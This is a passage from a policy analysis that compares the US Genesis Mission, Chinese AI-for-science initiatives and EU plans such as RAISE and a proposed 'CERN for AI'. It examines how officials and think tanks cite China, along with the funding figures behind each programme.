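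At the same hearing, John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, spoke mostly about Chinese spying on the laboratories, which he wanted the department to guard much more closely. This is an argument for protecting American research, regardless of how much Congress decides to spend on AI.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It takes up much of what FASST proposed. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform, then use it to train scientific foundation models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

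Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who leads the mission, presented it to a House committee on 10 December. In *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), he calls China "our only peer competitor and adversary" and warns that it "is racing ahead to outpace us if they can". He names no Chinese programme, budget or result. The committee would have learned more about Chinese intentions from China's 2023 deployment of AI for science and its 2025 AI Plus policy than from the image of a race.

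Gil said that AI models can do some work 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, so an adversary that adopted them first would be "1,000x better" rather than 10% better, as Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. But a faster calculation doesn't speed up a whole research project by the same factor. If simulations take a tenth of a project's time, making them 1,000 times faster shortens the project by only about a tenth, because people still have to do the rest of the work, including the experiments. The mission's own goal of doubling productivity in a decade is much more modest than Gil's warning.

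Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, make a fuller case in *The Genesis Mission*. They write that China is keeping pace with the United States, and in some areas outpacing it, in publications, research facilities, training of scientists and AI-driven discovery platforms. Publication counts support part of this claim, but Girishankar and Borges give no figures for the platforms, where public evidence is thinnest. They also argue that research productivity has stalled worldwide, as spending and staff grow faster than discoveries. This reason for Genesis would hold even if China had no AI programme.

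They also ask whether American pluralism can achieve what "China's centralized system does through command". The phrase overstates Beijing's control over its science programmes. Partners pay most of the cost of each project in China's AI Major Project, so Chinese officials also have to persuade laboratories, companies and local governments to take part. The American order relies on similar partnerships.

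### Small sums and familiar companies

The order committed no new money. The department has paid for the first steps with money from existing programmes and from a budget act that Congress passed in July 2025.

| Measure | Sum (US dollars) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FASST bill, 2024 | 2.4 billion a year for five years | Proposed |
| Budget act, July 2025 | 150 million for the department's scientific AI; 115 million for its nuclear weapons agency | Approved by Congress |
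| Genesis awards, December 2025 | 320 million | Awarded, mostly to national laboratories |
| Genesis call, March 2026 | 293 million | Applications due 28 April 2026 |

The rows overlap because the budget act paid for some of the December awards. The department had also opened the competitions for some of those awards in 2024, before Genesis existed. Even if the last two rows were entirely new money, they would total about a quarter of one year's funding under the FASST bill.

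Part of this spending is hard to separate from work on general AI. Gil told the House committee that the department was investing in "self-improving AI models", a phrase that elsewhere suggests a route to superintelligence, but Zhang reports that the 150 million dollars for such models will mainly fund cleaning and preparing scientific data. A 30-million-dollar award to a consortium led by Argonne does aim to build self-improving models, but for several fields of science and engineering.

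The choice of partners also makes the science programme harder to separate from the pursuit of AGI. CSIS lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic as partners, though it says their precise roles were still undefined. According to Gil, OpenAI has also installed one of its models on the department's classified nuclear weapons networks. Companies like these would receive the contracts in the USCC's AGI programme. The same overlap exists in China at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which treats scientific ability as a step towards AGI. Congress can judge the results against a scientific purpose, but that purpose can't guarantee that the computers and models will be used only for science.

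### Cuts elsewhere and the case for diffusion

At the December hearing, Representative Deborah Ross welcomed Genesis but pointed out that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science and cancelled billions of dollars in grants. In April 2026 Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, also called the $293 million "a good thing to do" but worried about the president's proposed 55% cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research (Liu 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

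The cut would take the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a reduction more than 16 times the size of the March call. Congress decides the final amount, but the request alone weakens the administration's argument about China. Helena Fu of the Department of Energy told the Senate in 2024 that the NSF funds researchers who go on to join the AI workforce, while the department takes on problems that need large teams. If she is right, a president worried about Chinese science would want to fund both.

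Gil was still pressing the comparison with China that April, when he told an audience at CSIS that the United States did not have the luxury of time and asked how fast its competitors, "namely China", were moving in this field. Liu does not quote an answer. The department was then still taking applications for first-phase awards of $500,000 to $750,000 and second-phase awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years, so it was too early to expect scientific results.

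Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the idea of a race to a single breakthrough. Liu reports that Ding expects the advantage to go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy and research, which takes skills, infrastructure and links between universities and industry. If Ding is right, Americans should watch AI Plus, with its adoption targets, more closely than any other Chinese policy, and a secret AGI project would matter less than Kuiken fears. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing along several lines, because of industry constraints as well as government policy.

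Ding's argument is weakest if AGI turns out to be as decisive as the USCC assumed, since a country that had it might use it to overcome a slow start in adoption. His argument also supports part of Genesis. Gil wants to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI, which is a form of diffusion, and that training depends on the universities that the NSF cut would hurt.

### How Chinese researchers use Genesis

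Chinese researchers began to cite Genesis within weeks. Li Yan directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) accepts that combining AI with science makes sense but rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Li argues that the Manhattan Project concentrated resources on one secret weapon, whereas AI advances through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing, and talent and technology cross borders. Li also expects trouble from American research cuts, power shortages and the difficulty of getting laboratories and companies to share data.

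Li writes that the American order names no country but is clearly aimed at China, then claims that it acknowledges American science is lagging behind China. The order can't acknowledge that explicitly without naming China. Li also cites the company models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as evidence of Chinese strength, much as Americans do.

Li's article warns Washington that a central national platform "likely underestimates" how decentralised innovation is. The warning applies just as well to the shared "scientific discovery system" that China's AI Major Project asked its grant-holders to join six months later.

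Other Chinese researchers try to learn from Genesis. In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 scientific and technological challenges for the mission. The following month Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Key Issues and AI Solutions for the 26 Challenges*, sorted them into six fields, examined how AI might help with each one, and drew lessons for China's national AI-for-science strategy. China's call for science agents followed in June. The order of events doesn't prove that the American list influenced the Chinese call, and Chinese ministries had been planning such work since 2023. But a Chinese official who wants a larger programme can now cite Genesis, as Gil cites China.

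## How EU advocates cite China

The clearest connection between EU policy and China's 2023 AI-for-science initiative is a footnote in the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science*, published on 8 October 2025. The Commission writes that the United States, China, Japan and the UK are "investing heavily" in AI in science and have launched national initiatives to strengthen their science and economies, gain technological sovereignty, protect national security and increase their political influence. The footnote gives one link for each country, and China's leads to Yang's short China Daily item of 28 March 2023.

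### What the footnote supports

Yang confirms that China has a national initiative. Besides the scientific fields and the plans for shared computing, the item covers a proposed "innovation consortium", support for mathematicians and physicists who move into this work, and attention to research ethics. It gives no funding figures, and it reports no results because the science ministry had only just launched the initiative. It does not mention sovereignty, national security or political influence, and the only international aim it describes is cooperation on problems such as cancer and climate change.

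So the source supports the claim that the initiative exists and, at most, the first motive, the wish to strengthen science, but not the claim of heavy investment. The Commission's sentence covers four countries, and some of the motives may come from the American, Japanese or British documents, but a reader can't tell which.

The Commission may still be right about China's motives. The State Council's 2017 plan calls AI a new focus of international competition, which is much closer to what the Commission wrote. The "AI Plus" policy, which puts science first, came out six weeks before the strategy. Either would have been a better source than a news item that was two and a half years old.

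A month later, Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, said nearly the opposite. She told a summit in Copenhagen that the United States and China were strong in AI but lacked "a strategy and dedicated actions on AI science", as Science|Business (2025) reported. The written strategy was closer to the truth about China. Russo cited China to argue that Europe could still get ahead, while the strategy cited it to argue that Europe was falling behind.

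### Papers and computing capacity

The European Commission writes that EU researchers led the world in papers using AI until 2017, and that China and the United States have since overtaken them, with China now first. The 2023 study it cites ranked the EU second, ahead of the United States, so it supports the claim about China better than the one about the United States.

The other figures are shares of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in specialised chips. The EU has less than 5%, the United States 75% and China 15%. The Commission credits these figures to a 2025 paper by Pilz and colleagues. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts Europe's share at 5%.

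These shares make the United States the EU's main rival in computing, with at least 15 times the EU's capacity and five times China's. Yet China leads in papers, so the number a country publishes evidently depends on much besides its stock of chips. Many scientists use small models that need little computing, although a team training a large scientific model may need a great deal.

The figures show that Europe has a small share of a resource that some research needs. They don't show how much of any country's capacity is open to scientists, because the strategy does not separate public machines from commercial ones. They also don't show that China's 2023 initiative worked, since China's lead in papers began years earlier. The Commission has more direct evidence from its own consultation, in which researchers across the EU reported trouble getting enough computing time or using it well. That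 would be a reason to spend money on computing even if China had no programme.

### RAISE and its pilot

The Commission's main response is the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE, a "virtual institute" that connects existing laboratories instead of building a new one. It aims to advance research that improves AI itself and to apply AI in other sciences. Thematic networks will bring together leading groups in a discipline. One in materials science, for example, would share data, models and automated laboratories. A separate network will link laboratories working on frontier AI, and doctoral programmes will train young scientists.

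RAISE is more than a science programme because it also aims to improve AI. The Commission also wants a "moonshot" project on next-generation AI in the EU research programme that starts in 2028. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, said in Copenhagen that the project would look beyond large language models to physics-based or science-based AI. He presented this as preparing for the next stage of AI rather than catching up in the current one.

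The pilot's funding is modest so far. The Commission launched it on 3 November 2025 with €108 million for 2026 and 2027 from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Science|Business put the total at €107 million and listed four planned calls: €30 million for scientific foundation models, €28 million for thematic networks, €30 million for doctoral training and €32 million for laboratory automation. The calls total €120 million, so some of the money probably comes from outside the pilot's core budget.

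The plan for 2026 was to open the call for foundation models in the first quarter and most other calls through the 2026–27 work programme. Under Horizon Europe's usual timetable, some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. The science agents in China's AI Major Project should be finished by then if they keep to their two-year schedule. China was not especially quick either, as that project opened its first public round more than three years after the 2023 announcement.

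Several people at the launch worried about delay and scale. Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist who co-writes an annual report on the AI industry, said that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association complained that RAISE could still be "anything to anybody". Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, pointed out that some running Horizon projects had fixed their plans before ChatGPT existed and could hardly change them.

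### A CERN for general-purpose AI

In July 2024 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Commission intends to keep that promise through RAISE. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a much larger project.

*CERN for AI*, the centre's 2024 proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, calls for an institution that builds trustworthy general-purpose models. It would put its researchers in one hub and about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips on no more than five campuses. Between three and ten research programmes would try different approaches to reliable AI, including ones that companies neglect. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or about €10–11.7 billion a year, compared with €54 million a year for RAISE's pilot.

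| EU spending | Amount per year | The centre's plan as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot, 2026–27 | €54 million | 185–216 |
| RAISE pilot plus gigafactory access, if spent in the same two years | up to €354 million | 28–33 |
| AI in science in Horizon Europe's 2025 work programme | about €700 million | 14–17 |

The first row makes the gap look larger than it is. Under the RAISE label, the Commission has also promised up to €600 million for access to "gigafactories", the very large AI computing centres that the EU plans to build with private partners. Horizon Europe also funds AI in science outside RAISE, but the last row covers only its 2025 work programme and leaves out grants for projects that researchers propose themselves. The European Research Council's grants alone came to about €450 million for AI in science in 2023. None of the rows include funding from national governments,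 which provide about 90% of public research funding in the EU.

The plans would also fund different things. In the centre's detailed estimate of €31.5 billion, chips, networking and buildings account for about €24.5 billion. Staff, energy and other running costs account for the other €7 billion, or €2.3 billion a year, which is still 43 times the pilot.

Juijn and colleagues also cite China, writing that large public and private investments are flowing into advanced AI there and in the United States, and that both countries will "solidify their leads" unless Europe acts. They give no figure for Chinese investment in that passage. Their figures for scale come from American companies, such as the $19 billion Microsoft was spending on data centres each quarter. They therefore base the size of the proposed European institution on American spending and add China as a second competitor.

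Juijn and colleagues also blame rivalry with China for some of the risk. They say American policymakers support AI companies because they believe the US is racing China, and that this race has led companies to cut corners on safety. They want Europe to pursue safer approaches rather than copy the leading companies. But they also wanted it to match those companies' computing power by 2026, a deadline that would have pressured their proposed institution to hurry.

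The Centre for Future Generations is less consistent in how it cites DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. In early 2025, its *Building CERN for AI* described DeepSeek as "relatively poorly-resourced" to argue that Europe could still compete with richer American companies. Its later *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* stressed that DeepSeek had still needed infrastructure worth billions, comparable to that of Western laboratories, to argue that Europe must concentrate its resources. DeepSeek may have had fewer resources than OpenAI and more than any European university, but its example can't strongly support both arguments at once.

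### Would European models increase the use of AI in science?

The Centre for Future Generations argues that European science makes weak use of AI because Europe lacks trustworthy AI of its own, and organisations hesitate to adopt systems they can't trust. It says general-purpose models already beat specialised ones at finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing illness, so Europe will fall behind if it builds only specialised tools. It therefore recommends that RAISE first develop European general-purpose models and then adapt them to materials science, medicine and other fields, while still building specialised systems where those work better.

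The technical part of this argument has some support from China, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory's general model did better than a specialised biology model on most tasks. The concern about trust is also real. In an Elsevier survey of more than 3,000 researchers worldwide, which Science|Business reported in November 2025, 39% called AI unreliable and 22% called it trustworthy.

The argument is weak where it moves from the need for trustworthy AI to the need for European AI. In the same survey, 58% of researchers had used an AI tool for work, up from 37% a year earlier, so use was rising quickly despite the doubts. A European laboratory could also start from an open model made elsewhere, as the Shanghai team did with a model from Alibaba. The centre answers that foreign suppliers may raise prices or withdraw, and Juijn and colleagues point to products that Apple and Meta had kept out of the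 EU. This is a good reason to want a European alternative, but it has more to do with future access than with why scientists use little AI today. Juijn and colleagues also accept that building everything from scratch makes less sense for a European institution if open models keep up with the best closed ones.

### Whether either plan deserves the name

Hoos and Irgens, chair and deputy chair of the European AI laboratory confederation CAIRNE, accuse the Commission of "playing with words" when it compares its plans to CERN. They attribute CERN's success to six features: an international treaty, independence from companies and single governments, a governing body with both scientific and political delegates, stable long-term public funding, concentration in one place, and scientists who come from all member states and later take their knowledge home.

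RAISE clearly lacks at least the treaty, the long-term funding and the single site. Its fellowships and exchange schemes come closest to the last feature. The Centre for Future Generations' plan would not meet the whole list either. The think tank wants to set up its institution under existing EU law, as a "joint undertaking", and to take money from companies, whereas Hoos and Irgens insist that CERN's funding is only public. The think tank's version would resemble CERN mostly in concentration and ambition.

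The Commission had expert support for spreading the institute across several sites. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) recommended a publicly funded "distributed institute" that would give researchers computing power, good datasets, specialist help and training. The advisers noted that a big-science project may need a single site if it depends on one physical instrument, but that others work as networks. They wanted the institute to support scientists in every field, especially those where AI is still rare, rather than pursue a single flagship goal. Many scholars, including leading AI experts, barely knew how to access the tools and computers that Europe already had.

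Juijn and colleagues reply that chips must exchange data at high speed while they train a large model, so scattering machines across the continent would waste public money. They also think that AI talent is too scarce to spread thinly. They are probably right about training one very large model, but a distant campus of 40,000 superchips does little for a soil scientist who needs a clean dataset and a colleague who understands machine learning. In its later response to the Commission, the centre moved partway towards the advisers' position by proposing a central hub alongside research programmes across Europe.

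### The same rival in both cases

EU advocates cite China in support of different policies. The Commission uses China's 2023 initiative and the country's lead in papers to justify distributed networks for science. The Centre for Future Generations uses Chinese investment and progress in AI to justify a concentrated effort on general-purpose models. In a survey of policy abroad, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors cites China's 2017 plan but not the 2023 initiative. It ranks China second in AI and notes the country's difficulties with talent and advanced chips. It also describes China as a research partner, but warns that many joint European-Chinese results in AI have military or surveillance uses.

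Each side can find something in China that supports its design, because the comparison shows only that Europe has a strong competitor. Whether Europe should buy datasets for chemists or a cluster for training large models depends on which obstacle holds its researchers back and how much it would lose by relying on foreign models.

Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, extend the comparison to AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people "at most economically useful cognitive work". They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They contrast Europe with China, citing China's industrial scale, talent and "centralised decision-making capacity". Even so, they ask the Commission's president only for a report on how to prepare for AGI, not for a European project to build it.

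Hoos and Irgens never mention China. They argue that Europe has become a "technological vassal" of a few American companies and needs a shared research centre to regain control. Their case does not depend on China having an AI programme.
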